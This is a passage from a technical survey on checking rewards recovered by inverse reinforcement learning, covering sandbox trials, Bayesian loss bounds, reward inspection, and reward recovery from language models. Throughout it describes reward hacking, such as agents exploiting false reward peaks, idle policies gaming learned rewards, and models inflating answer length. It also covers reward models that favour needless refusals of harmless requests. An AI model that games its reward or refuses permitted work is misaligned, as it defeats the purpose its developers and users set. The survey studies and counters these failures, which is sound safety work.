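The developer can avoid most of this danger by running small trials in a sandbox, an isolated simulation where the agent's actions have no outside effects. The trials can start with short training runs and weak agents, then move to longer runs and stronger agents, while someone checks the agents' behaviour at regular intervals. If an early trial exposes a false peak, the developer can stop after little training.

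A failed trial can also help correct the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train an agent on a flawed reward and compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy the developer already considers safe. The algorithm learns a correction to the reward from preferences between paired trajectories, which were simulated in their experiments. Where the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, the algorithm favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one. A new agent then trains on the corrected reward, and the process repeats. Their method starts from a hand-written reward, but a developer could try it on one recovered from demonstrations.

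Small trials are less convincing when they find no error in the reward, because a weak agent may have missed it. The final trials should therefore train agents at least as capable as the one the developer plans to use, for at least as long. This gives up much of the savings, but a simulated crash is still harmless. The simulator must also include the situations where the reward might be wrong. If the real environment has a shortcut that the simulator lacks, simulated training cannot show what the agent would do after finding that shortcut.

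## Checking a recovered reward when the true reward is unknown

A retraining test scores the new agent with the true reward, which only a benchmark's designer has. A developer who recovers a reward from real drivers can hold back some of their demonstrations and check how well the reward predicts them. But this tests the reward and the behavioural model together, and a wrong combination of the two may still predict well. Steinhardt and Evans argue that machine learning predicts observable quantities well but is less reliable about hidden ones, such as preferences. In the earlier experiments on 14-by-14 grids, the planner that best predicted the demonstrators' moves produced rewards that earned an agent only 2.6% of the maximum.

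### Bounding how much a policy could lose

Bayesian IRL returns a posterior, a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain the demonstrations. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) use the posterior to estimate how badly a policy might do:

1. Draw many rewards at random from the posterior.
2. For each reward, compute the policy's loss, which is the return of the best possible policy minus the return of this one.
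3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report a loss near the top of the list as the bound.

The developer chooses how much of the posterior the bound should cover, for example 95%. With 100 sampled losses, the 95th smallest is the natural estimate, but the sample may contain too few bad rewards by chance. Brown and Niekum therefore move further up the list, to position

k = ⌈Nα + 1.645 · √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉,

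where N is the number of losses, α is the share to cover, and 1.645 gives 95% confidence that the chosen loss is high enough. For 100 losses and α = 0.95, this is 95 + 3.58 − 0.5 = 98.08, which rounds up to 99.

Suppose that 93 of 100 losses are below 0.04 and the other seven are 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.90. The 95th smallest is 0.05, but the method uses the 99th, 0.12, as its bound. With 10,000 losses it would use the 9,536th, so the extra margin above the 95th percentile almost disappears. The bound would still be 0.12 if the largest loss were 90 instead of 0.90. Brown and Niekum mention alternatives such as conditional value at risk, which averages the worst cases. The average of the worst five losses here is about 0.25.

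They tested the method on 200 random nine-by-nine grids with perfect demonstrations. With nine demonstrations, the 95% bound exceeded the true loss by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.94 after a single demonstration. Averaged over different numbers of demonstrations, the 95% bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of cases, and a 99% bound was high enough in all of them. An older guarantee gave a bound of 47.53 after nine demonstrations, which was correct but uninformative because no policy on these grids can lose more than 10.

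The bounds were less reliable when the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. When the algorithm used a β of 50, which treats the demonstrator as almost perfect, the bound was often lower than the true loss. Values of β between 1 and 10 gave highly accurate bounds. Earlier researchers had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrations, so a developer who copied one of them could easily get a bound that was too low.

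The method can assess any policy, including one produced by a sandbox retraining test. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum used one demonstration of safe driving to compare three policies. The bound was 0.85 for a policy that avoided other cars, 1.09 for one that ignored them and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A simpler method, which compared how often each policy and the demonstrator encountered each feature, rated the safe policy worst. That policy tended to stay in the right lane, while the demonstrator changed lanes at random, and collisions were too rare to outweigh this difference in lane use.

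### Bounds from ranked demonstrations

Standard Bayesian IRL has to solve the whole task again for every reward it considers. Brown (2020), whose dissertation *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* brings this line of work together, says the bounds need few demonstrations but are too slow to compute for complex tasks. Brown's solution is to learn from ranked demonstrations.

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) present this method, Bayesian REX, in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. It uses the same formula as T-REX to calculate the probability that one trajectory ranks above another, but it returns a posterior over rewards instead of a single reward. A neural network first learns to summarise each game screen in 64 numbers. The researchers then freeze the network, so only the weights on those numbers vary between sampled rewards. A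 laptop can sample 100,000 rewards in about five minutes, whereas standard Bayesian IRL would take more than ten hours to draw one sample for an Atari game.

The researchers used the 5th percentile of a policy's predicted return as a lower bound on how well it would do. They noticed that agents with high true scores also tended to play longer games. A learned reward that added a small amount for every step could therefore make a long game look good even if the agent did the wrong thing. To check for this, they tested policies that did nothing and let the game run on.

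| Game and policy | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, weakest partly trained agent | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, agent trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |

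In Beam Rider, doing nothing has the highest average predicted return, but its very low 5th percentile shows that it is very risky. In Breakout, the 5th percentile is slightly higher for doing nothing than for the weakest agent, and by far the lowest for the agent that played best. No demonstration had scored more than 32, so the posterior still included rewards that penalise hitting the upper rows of bricks.

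The researchers corrected this by adding two more rankings, which placed one game by the best agent above all the original demonstrations and one game of doing nothing below them. The 5th percentile rose to 289.1 for the best agent and fell to −13.5 for doing nothing. But a developer can only correct the reward for a policy that someone has thought to test, and the researchers already suspected that doing nothing would exploit the reward.

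The method also correctly ranked a player who only pretended to play Beam Rider, moving and shooting while trying not to hit enemies. This player's 5th percentile was 2.4, compared with 4.5 for a poor player who was really trying and 5.8 for a good one, which matches the order of their true scores. However, the posterior covers only uncertainty about the final layer's weights. If the frozen network leaves out something important about the screen, every sampled reward will leave it out too, and the bound will not reflect the omission.

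### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

A developer can also use a bound to decide when to stop collecting data. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) divides a policy's loss by the difference in return between the best policy and a random one. The result is 0 for the best policy and 1 for a policy that only matches the random one, so a developer can set a limit without knowing the scale of the reward. After each demonstration, the algorithm updates the posterior, finds the best policy for the most probable reward and computes a bound on its normalised loss. Data collection continues until the bound falls below the limit.

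They compared this rule with two simpler ones. One stops when the policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row, which can happen just because those demonstrations repeat the same information. The other sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy matches all of them. On grids and in a driving simulator, the bound was almost always right about whether the policy was good enough. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the set-aside rule, but its advantage in accuracy over that rule was not statistically significant.

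The rule also worked despite some noise. It correctly identified when to stop more than 95% of the time until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. False approvals, the more dangerous error, stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

In a study with 11 people, the new rule needed demonstrations in 22% of the grid's states, compared with 64% for the set-aside rule. Participants rated how well the final policy matched what they wanted. The average rating was 4.31 out of 5 for the new rule and 4.00 for the set-aside rule, but the difference was not significant. On average, 14% of participants' demonstrations on the grid were suboptimal, even though the task mostly involved choosing one of four directions.

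The algorithm correctly requested more demonstrations when the ones it had were ambiguous or repetitive. But if a demonstrator has a consistent habit, the demonstrations agree with each other and the posterior narrows. The stopping rule may then end data collection too early, with a policy that includes the habit. Neither the noise experiment nor the user study tested this.

### A short test of whether two rewards agree

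If a person can say what they want, a developer can check an agent directly. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for the shortest set of questions that would determine whether an agent is aligned with a person. They define aligned to mean that every policy optimal for the agent's reward is also optimal for the person's.

Suppose the person's reward is −1 for each cell of dry land and −50 for each cell of water. One route to a goal crosses three cells of land, and another crosses one cell of land and one of water. Ignoring discounting, the first route has two more land cells and one fewer water cell, so an aligned agent must satisfy

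2 × (land reward) − (water reward) > 0.

Under the person's own reward, the difference is −2 + 50 = 48. Under a recovered reward of −1 for land and −1.5 for water, it is −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, which is negative, so the recovered reward fails. A complete test has one such inequality for every state and every pair of a best action and a worse one, but most of these inequalities are redundant. In a grid world with an island, two questions about pairs of routes were enough.

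An exact test exists if the agent acts optimally for its own reward, and that reward and the true reward are weighted sums of the same features. The tester must also be able to query the agent's reward weights, rewards, values or preferences between trajectories. Observing its actions is not enough, because an agent that acts well once may act differently the next time. A developer who has recovered a reward as a weighted sum can read the weights directly.

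The exact test also requires the person's reward, which is harder to obtain. In a driving simulator, the researchers estimated it from answers to questions about which of two trajectories was better, then kept the most useful questions as the test. With simulated people, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of them had only six questions. In a pilot study using the researchers' own preferences, the best accuracy was 72%. That figure is uncertain because the researchers judged each reward by whether one optimal trajectory looked reasonable, and a reward can pass this check but be wrong in places the trajectory never visits.

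They also proved that two carefully designed environments are enough to check a reward for every environment with the same states. Suppose the person's reward is rescaled so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, and some state is worth 0.6. In the first environment, the agent can stay in that state or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability 0.55 and otherwise to the worst. In the second, the probability is 0.65. An agent that stays in the first environment and gambles in the second must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65. If the agent passes this test for every state and the discount rate is 0.9, it loses at most 1 out of a possible 10 in total discounted reward in any environment with those states. But to design the gambles, the tester must already know what every state is worth to the person.

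### Looking inside the reward

A developer can look for errors in a recovered reward without a complete statement of what people want. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the reward. They made one kind by measuring how much the reward changes when a single pixel changes slightly, and another by blurring one region at a time. They then used images they made by hand to test what the maps suggested about the reward.

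On a simple grid, an agent earned a reward of 1 for covering a green goal block, which appeared in one of two corners. The saliency map suggested that the learned reward did not depend on where the goal had been before the move. The researchers suspected that the learned reward was 1 whenever no goal block was visible, and images made by hand supported this. With the goal removed, the learned reward was close to 1 even though the agent had reached nothing. With two goals, it was close to 0 when the agent reached one.

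Yet agents trained on this reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, on the original grid and on a grid with two goals. The reward would fail badly if the grid had an object that removed all the goals, because an agent would head for that object. Inspecting the reward revealed this flaw without the need to build such a grid, but it couldn't show how often the flaw would matter.

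Results from two Atari games are another reason not to judge a reward by its saliency map. In Breakout, the recovered reward depended mostly on the ball, which seems sensible. In Seaquest, it depended mostly on the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. When the researchers hid the score, the Seaquest reward became much noisier, but agents trained on it earned 58% as much as agents trained on the true reward in the same version of the game. In Breakout, the figure was 35%, although hiding the score had barely changed the recovered reward.

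These rewards came from regression on correct reward values, so they had none of the errors that demonstrators introduce. Rewards from IRL are harder to interpret because shaping can make a correct reward look strange. Michaud and colleagues note that a large change in a reward may not affect behaviour, while swapping the values of the best and second-best states may change behaviour completely. They also warn that an inspection that finds no problems could create a false sense of security.

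### When the posterior is confident and wrong

The bounds and the stopping rule depend on the behavioural model that produced the posterior. The earlier demonstrator, out of habit, takes the worse of two actions 60% of the time, although they value the better one 0.41 more. After 10,000 choices, almost every reward in a Boltzmann posterior favours the worse action. An agent that always takes this action has zero loss under those rewards, so the bound is zero, but its true loss is 0.41 each time. Sampling more rewards would only estimate the same wrong posterior more precisely.

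In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study a related error, in which the algorithm is wrong about which options the person considered. For example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they haven't noticed a cheaper one with more in it. An algorithm that assumes they saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging or paying more.

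In experiments on 20-by-20 grids, the researchers compared the posterior based on the routes a simulated person had considered with one based on a wrong list of routes. The posterior tended to be too narrow when the wrong list left out some of those routes, and too wide when it added routes the person had not considered. The median effect on the agent's return was zero, but using the wrong list was very harmful in a few cases.

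Another experiment used a more realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person crossed some lava instead. The algorithm treated the better route as one the person had rejected, and the agent's return fell by 0.666. The resulting posterior was wrong but wider than the correct one. Systematic bias therefore doesn't always make a posterior too narrow. A wide posterior can prompt a developer to investigate, but the size of the bound doesn't show whether the behavioural model is right.

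If a person takes a route that isn't on the algorithm's list of possible routes, the list must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend falling back on a safe policy. Most habits don't contradict the model this way, because the Boltzmann model gives every available action some probability.

### Softer models, several models and human judges

One response is to trust each demonstration less, either by lowering β or by using a heavier-tailed likelihood that gives bad actions a higher probability. For random errors, Brown and Niekum found that lowering β from 50 to 10 or less made the bounds reliable again. Zheng and colleagues' long-tailed prior on each action's reliability also helped with occasional bad actions.

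When a person's errors are habitual, a model that assumes noisier choices (a lower β) only delays the algorithm's confidence in the wrong answer. Suppose the algorithm has to decide which of two actions a person prefers, and assumes that the difference in reward is 1. The person takes the worse action in 60 of 100 choices. With β = 1, the odds in favour of the wrong answer are e²⁰, or about 485 million to one. With β = 0.1, they are only e², or about 7 to one, but after 1,000 choices in the same proportions they are again e²⁰. The same happens eventually with any likelihood, however heavy its tails, that always makes the better action more probable.

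Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating how reliable each demonstrator is before collecting the main data, then setting β to match. This would help account for a person's random errors, but a single number can't describe the direction of their systematic ones.

A developer could instead compute the bound under several behavioural models, such as a Boltzmann demonstrator, a short-sighted one and one with a particular habit. The experiments in *Human irrationality* are good evidence that the choice of model matters, since even a rough model of a bias often did better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. If the bounds differ widely, the result depends on an assumption that the demonstrations may not be enough to test.

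Averaging the models can hide this disagreement. Suppose one model explains the 60% choices as a preference and another explains them as a habit, and both fit equally well. The relative weight of the two models then stays the same however many demonstrations the developer collects. A 95% bound would include the loss of 0.41 if the developer initially gave the habit a probability of 10%, but would be zero if they gave it 3%. Reporting the highest bound from any plausible model avoids this, but it can be very cautious and still misses biases that nobody has modelled.

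Judgements from people can add information that the demonstrations lack. Someone who brakes late out of habit may still recognise, when watching two recordings, that braking earlier is better. Testing the reward on held-out recordings of the same person's driving wouldn't reveal this, because they would contain the same habit. The two extra rankings in Brown and colleagues' Breakout experiment show how much a few judgements can change, although the researchers knew the true scores and chose which games to rank. The 72% accuracy in the driving pilot is less encouraging for real preferences.

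This check does not need many judgements. If a recovered reward ranks 10% of pairs of trajectories wrongly, 29 pairs chosen at random have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. The judge still has to notice the mistake, and people who share the demonstrators' habit may miss it. Some of the recordings should show an agent trained on the recovered reward, because a reward with a false peak may rank every pair of human trajectories correctly.

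## Rewards recovered from the behaviour of language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning on a reward they can inspect, such as the score from a program that detects toxic text. Researchers can run IRL on the fine-tuned model's replies and compare the recovered reward with the one used in training, a comparison they can't make for human drivers.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

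A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt and the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. Each action adds a token to the text, so the transitions are known exactly, which avoids the errors about dynamics that Skalse and Abate analysed. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the prompt as the state and the whole reply as the action. The task then ends after one step, so the discount rate doesn't matter, and potential shaping can only add the same constant to the reward of every reply to a given prompt.

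Fine-tuning usually rewards the model for good replies and penalises it for drifting away from the original model. If β sets the size of the penalty and π₀ is the original model, the best policy is

π(reply | prompt) ∝ π₀(reply | prompt) · exp(R(reply)/β).

This is the Boltzmann rule with each reply weighted by its probability under the original model. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training raises the probability of one reply from 5% to 20% and lowers that of another from 10% to 5%. The first reply's reward must then exceed the second's by 0.1 × (ln 4 − ln 0.5), or about 0.21.

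A fully trained model therefore behaves as the algorithm assumes, unlike any human demonstrator. The algorithm can also sample the original model as a baseline for behaviour without the reward. A method that will have to learn from people must at least recover the reward under these conditions.

Even training a model to copy demonstrations produces a reward implicitly. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Imitation* that such training is a special case of an IRL method called inverse Q-learning. They extracted a reward for each token from the trained model, then trained the model further on that reward, which improved its results on instruction-following tests.

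### Recovering a toxicity reward

Joselowitz and colleagues trained two Pythia models that are tiny by current standards (70 million and 410 million parameters) to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward. Their IRL algorithm then learned a reward that scores non-toxic text above toxic text by a margin. The algorithm drew its training data from 1,500 labelled comments in a public dataset, which they describe as learning from "perfect demonstrations".

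They report that the recovered rewards classified text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The accuracies calculated from their breakdown of errors on 500 held-out comments are lower. The smaller model's reward correctly classified 99.2% of the non-toxic comments but only 50% of the toxic ones, or 74.6% overall. The larger model's reward correctly classified 74.0% of the non-toxic comments and 95.2% of the toxic ones, or 84.6% overall.

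These figures compare the recovered reward with human labels, not with the true reward that trained the model. The larger model's recovered reward agreed with the true reward on only 72% of the comments. On another 14.6%, the recovered reward matched the human label but the true reward did not. These cases make the recovered reward better at detecting toxicity but less faithful to the true reward.

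Several different rewards also fitted about equally well. Joselowitz and colleagues kept the reward from each of 60 rounds of training and compared eight that classified text well. Some penalised toxic text heavily, while others gave clean text large bonuses. The researchers consider this variety an advantage, since a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. Some of the variation is harmless, but two rewards that separate toxic from clean text equally well may rank two clean replies differently, and toxicity labels can't show which ranking is right.

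They then trained new models on the recovered rewards. The table shows the probability of toxic text on a standard set of prompts.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on true reward | Trained on recovered reward | Trained on reward recovered from a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

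For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the true one. The similar result for the larger model is weaker evidence, because even the true reward lowered toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points.

The last column shows the study's closest test of poor demonstrations. In the failed runs, reinforcement learning had barely changed how toxic the model's text was, so the algorithm had little difference to learn from between the replies before and after training. The reward recovered from the smaller model classified every held-out comment as non-toxic, and training a new model on it made that model more toxic than it was at the start.

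A developer with some labelled text would notice this failure, since the reward does no better than guessing. But checking whether the reward is stable under added noise would have been misleading. When the researchers added random noise to the learned rewards, the classifications from the failed ones hardly changed, because their scores were so large that the noise made little difference.

### Accurate recovery of a flawed reward

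In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested recovery on a larger model, Llama-2-7B, and on broader objectives such as helpfulness. They fine-tuned the model on each of five known reward models. Their algorithm takes one reply from the fine-tuned model and four from the original, and learns a reward that picks out the fine-tuned model's reply. On average, the recovered and true rewards ranked two replies the same way 85.8% of the time.

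New models trained on the recovered rewards also did well. In one comparison, the original model earned an average true reward of 2.15 and the fine-tuned model earned 4.55. A new model trained on the recovered reward earned 4.41, achieving 94% of that improvement, while one trained to copy the fine-tuned model's replies earned 3.78. This is good evidence that a recovered reward can train a new language model, but the experiment only tested a new model that started from the same original model and used the same training settings.

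Reward models often favour long answers or needless refusals, and a reward accurately recovered from a language model that learned these habits will favour them too. Beigi and colleagues split the recovered reward into separate features and looked for those that were unusually active in known examples of a fault. Penalising these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the fault, so it can't find faults that nobody has noticed.

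*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to pairs of replies that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Zheng and colleagues did the opposite with taxi routes, giving less weight to actions that fitted the reward badly. Extra weight makes sense if the poor fit is due to an error in the reward, which is likely when the demonstrations come from a well-trained model. If the poor fit is due to a demonstrator's mistake, extra weight increases that mistake's influence on the reward.

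Their results also show that a reward can classify text better while being further from the true reward. The version that best separated toxic from non-toxic text had a STARC distance of 0.822 from the true reward, compared with 0.709 for ordinary maximum entropy IRL. (The paper's text gives this version the lowest distance, which contradicts its table.) When another model was retrained, about 6% of its replies were toxic with the new method, 9% with standard IRL and 4% with the true reward. Because the distances and the retraining results come from different models, they don't show whether classification performance or STARC distance better predicts the results of retraining.

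### Uncertainty about a model's objective

Bou and colleagues recover a posterior over rewards instead of a single reward. A frozen language model turns each reply into a list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm starts with a normal distribution over each weight and narrows it using pairs of replies, one from a detoxified model and one from the original. It processes the pairs in five batches, using the posterior from each batch as the prior for the next.

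For a model with a billion parameters, processing the data in five batches gave a much narrower posterior than a single round, but about the same accuracy on pairs (75% against 76%). Bou and colleagues conclude that the batches removed ambiguity, but exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrives all at once or in batches. Either the single round used less data, or their approximation made the posterior narrower.

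To test whether the posterior could reveal shortcuts, they inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts. The sampled rewards disagreed more about replies to these prompts. When a reply to an altered prompt was compared with a reply to an unaltered one, the amount of disagreement correctly identified which was which 86% to 88% of the time. A toxicity classifier's score did so only 55% to 58% of the time.

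The disagreement also rose with a reply's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This is not very surprising, because when a reward is a weighted sum of features with uncertain weights, its variance is a sum of squared features, which grows almost automatically as a text becomes more unusual. The measure is useful for finding unfamiliar inputs, but it could miss a shortcut that appears throughout the demonstrations, because the shortcut would be familiar and the sampled rewards might all agree on it.

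Bou and colleagues found stronger evidence when they trained new models on the average reward after each batch. The model trained on the first batch's reward learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", but it ended up more toxic than models trained on later rewards. The rewards from batches two to five reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. More data from a consistent demonstrator therefore fixed a reward that had been unsafe to train on.

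All of these results concerned short continuations of about 20 tokens and one narrow goal. Bou and colleagues also recovered a helpfulness reward, which ranked pairs correctly about 73% of the time. Increasing the model from one billion to eight billion parameters raised that accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They reported retraining results only for toxicity, so it is unclear whether a helpfulness reward of that accuracy would be good enough to train on.

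### Learning from written demonstrations

More recently, researchers have learned rewards from example answers instead of from a model trained on a known reward. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) used 4,000 answers from GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children. Despite the title, they used no human demonstrations. Their reward uses eight features of an answer: its helpfulness and harmlessness as scored by another model, its mix of five topics, and its length. They fitted the reward to distinguish the demonstrations from answers by the model being trained.

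They first trained a small model to copy the demonstrations, then trained it further on the recovered reward. An AI judge compared the results with the original model's answers.

| Training after copying | Comparisons won against the original model |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| Frozen reward | 58.1% |
| Frozen reward without the length feature | 83.7% |
| Reward updated during training | 85.8% |

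The frozen reward made the model much worse. Its answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the reward scored the demonstrations above the model's answers only 7.6% of the time. The researchers traced the problem to positive weights on length, which were easy to see because the reward had few features.

Updating the reward kept the answers near 648 tokens. But this leaves a developer with no finished reward to test before training starts, and the final reward might still fail to train a new model. As in the PointMaze experiment, the frozen reward failed even though nobody had added errors to the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues note that *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which uses human demonstrations, had a similar problem with length when it learned from complete stories, and that summarising the stories made training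 more stable.

A reward for reasoning learned from good demonstrations alone can also track a solution's format more closely than its correctness. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learned a reward from worked solutions to school maths problems. At first, the reward had a correlation of 0.28 with the solution's format and 0.18 with its correctness. After the researchers added information about whether final answers agreed, along with deliberately damaged solutions, the correlation with correctness rose to 0.54 and the correlation with format fell to 0.11.

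### What happens when the data is corrupted

None of these studies gave the demonstrators a known habit and then trained a model on the recovered reward. The earlier tool-use experiment came close, but it didn't include training a model to write replies. The best evidence about corrupted data comes from rewards learned from preference labels, each of which records which of two replies a person prefers.

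*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped up to half of the labels at random before training reward models. The average difference in reward between preferred and rejected replies halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for one model and about 33% for another. Accuracy was much less sensitive to the swaps. Coin flips in the earlier two-choice example similarly weakened the inferred preference without reversing it.

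The swaps weakened the reward and also made it favour longer replies more strongly. Its correlation with reply length was 0.16 with correct labels and 0.39 when half the labels were wrong, so that they contained no information about quality. A new model could exploit this by writing longer replies.

Other results are more reassuring about random errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the scaling trend was the same as with clean labels, even though about a third of the 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. The paper's theory predicts that noisy labels require more comparisons. But the noise came from the standard preference model, a form of Boltzmann choice. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on a standard test when a quarter of its training data had random labels, and 0.757 when half did.

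*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Unlike real errors, random swaps affect easy and difficult prompts equally, so they may understate the damage to a reward on the difficult ones. These percentages also can't serve as limits for errors in demonstrations, because labels compare two replies directly, while a demonstration only shows what someone wrote.

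A retrained model can also do well for reasons unrelated to the reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers in the training data with the model's most common wrong answers, then rewarded the model for matching them. Qwen models could still solve new problems when almost all the training answers were wrong. Llama models tended to earn high rewards in training but did worse on new problems. A badly wrong reward might therefore pass a retraining test on a Qwen model. Training a second copy of the model on a deliberately wrong reward would show how much of the improvement depends on the reward being right.

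## What a test before training would have to include

Each check described so far misses errors that another would catch. A developer can combine them into one test and run it before training the agent meant for real use. The test itself involves training, but only of trial agents in a sandbox.

### Deciding what the reward is for

The developer first writes down where the new agent will work, how long it will train and how much true reward it may lose. Without these limits, there would always be another setting to test. Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved that earning nearly all the available reward in one setting guarantees nothing about the share earned in another.

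*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* judges a reward by its worst loss over a stated set of environments. For an environment outside the set, the paper's bound on the loss has an extra term that more demonstrations inside the set cannot reduce. In tests on 1,000 new environments, the worst loss was 0.18 after 100 demonstrations in a single environment and about 0.03 after 100 demonstrations spread over ten varied environments.

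### Recovering the reward a second time

The central part of the test is simulated recovery:

1. Treat the recovered reward as if it were the true one.
2. Simulate demonstrators who pursue it.
3. Corrupt their demonstrations in a known way.
4. Run the same IRL algorithm on the corrupted demonstrations.
5. Compare the second reward with the first.

Cognitive scientists use the same procedure without the third step and call it parameter recovery. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend it before interpreting a fitted model. They simulated a player choosing between two slot machines, then tried to recover the player's learning rate and β. The estimates of β were good between 1 and 10 and worse outside that range, so Wilson and Collins advise simulating the range of values that appears in real data. *Estimating the Reliability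 and Stability of Cognitive Processes* starts from values fitted to real participants, much as an IRL developer would start from the recovered reward.

Some runs should leave out the corruption, because an algorithm can recover different rewards even from identical data. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recovered rewards from 52 people playing a road-crossing game. When they repeated adversarial IRL on the same person's data with a different random seed, the two rewards had an average correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for their own method.

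Simulated recovery tests whether the procedure is stable, not whether the first reward it recovered was correct. The simulated demonstrators act on that reward, so a good algorithm will recover any errors in it too. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior* likewise notes that a model can be self-consistent whether or not it reflects reality. Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario, since real behaviour is almost certainly more complex than the model. Failure is more informative, because there is little reason to trust an algorithm on human demonstrations if it can't recover a reward from simulated demonstrators that fit its assumptions exactly.

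### Choosing which errors to simulate

The test should cover every kind of error the real demonstrations might plausibly contain, such as random slips, shared habits, a few careless contributors and faulty sensors. Passing with one kind of error is no evidence of passing with another, as the results on the Delft grid showed.

The test needs to include each kind of error at several levels of severity, ideally up to the level at which the recovered reward fails. The developer can then compare that level with an estimate of how often the real demonstrators err, perhaps based on tasks where they were assigned a goal.

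The developer doesn't know which habits people have, so each run should draw a new habit and give it to every simulated demonstrator. If each demonstrator had a different habit, the habits would partly cancel out, and the developer would learn little about the effect of shared ones.

### Comparing rewards and training trial agents

A reward distance such as STARC compares the two rewards quickly and can cover situations that a trial agent never reaches. But the distance can be small even when the second reward contains an error that an agent would exploit, so the developer also needs to train agents on the second reward.

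Some of these agents should train in changed environments. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recovered rewards for a simulated recommendation system and then changed which items the system could offer. With two existing methods, the new policies lost about 17 percentage points of return for every extra 10% of time they spent in situations outside the demonstrations. The paper's own method showed no clear loss.

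Trial agents should also train for as long as the final agent will. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired rewards with feedback, then trained new policies on them. Longer training improved the results in a pandemic simulation, but in a glucose-monitoring task, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

The developer should list the kinds of failure that matter and count each one separately, because an average can hide them. In the drawer task from *CriticHack*, training on the learned reward raised a physical robot's success rate from 10.8% to 17.5%, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3%. The reward's overall accuracy hid this problem, because the reward ranked a success above a failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

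The paper also describes a check to run before any trial agent trains. The developer names a possible failure, runs the starting policy, labels each attempt, and compares the average reward of attempts that fail this way with that of the attempts they could replace. If the failures score higher, training will probably make them more common. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its predictions were right in all nine of the paper's studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. But the check only covers failures that someone has thought to name.

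### Fixing the pass mark and the number of runs

Wilson and Collins say there is no rule of thumb for when a model is good enough. So the developer has to base the pass mark on the stated use, for example by deciding how much reward an agent can lose before a run counts as a failure.

Analysis choices should be made before seeing any results, because they can change the findings. Kim and colleagues measured how strongly people's planning depended on the situation and compared this with their anxiety scores. The correlation was −0.08 with one stopping point for fitting the model and −0.35 with a much later one, although the model's predictions on new data had become worse by then. They chose a stopping point by a rule that ignored the anxiety scores, and they set aside their test episodes before any evaluation.

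The number of runs follows from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use this to interpret small medical trials in which no patient comes to harm. For 95% confidence they set the chance equal to 0.05, which gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result:

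p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

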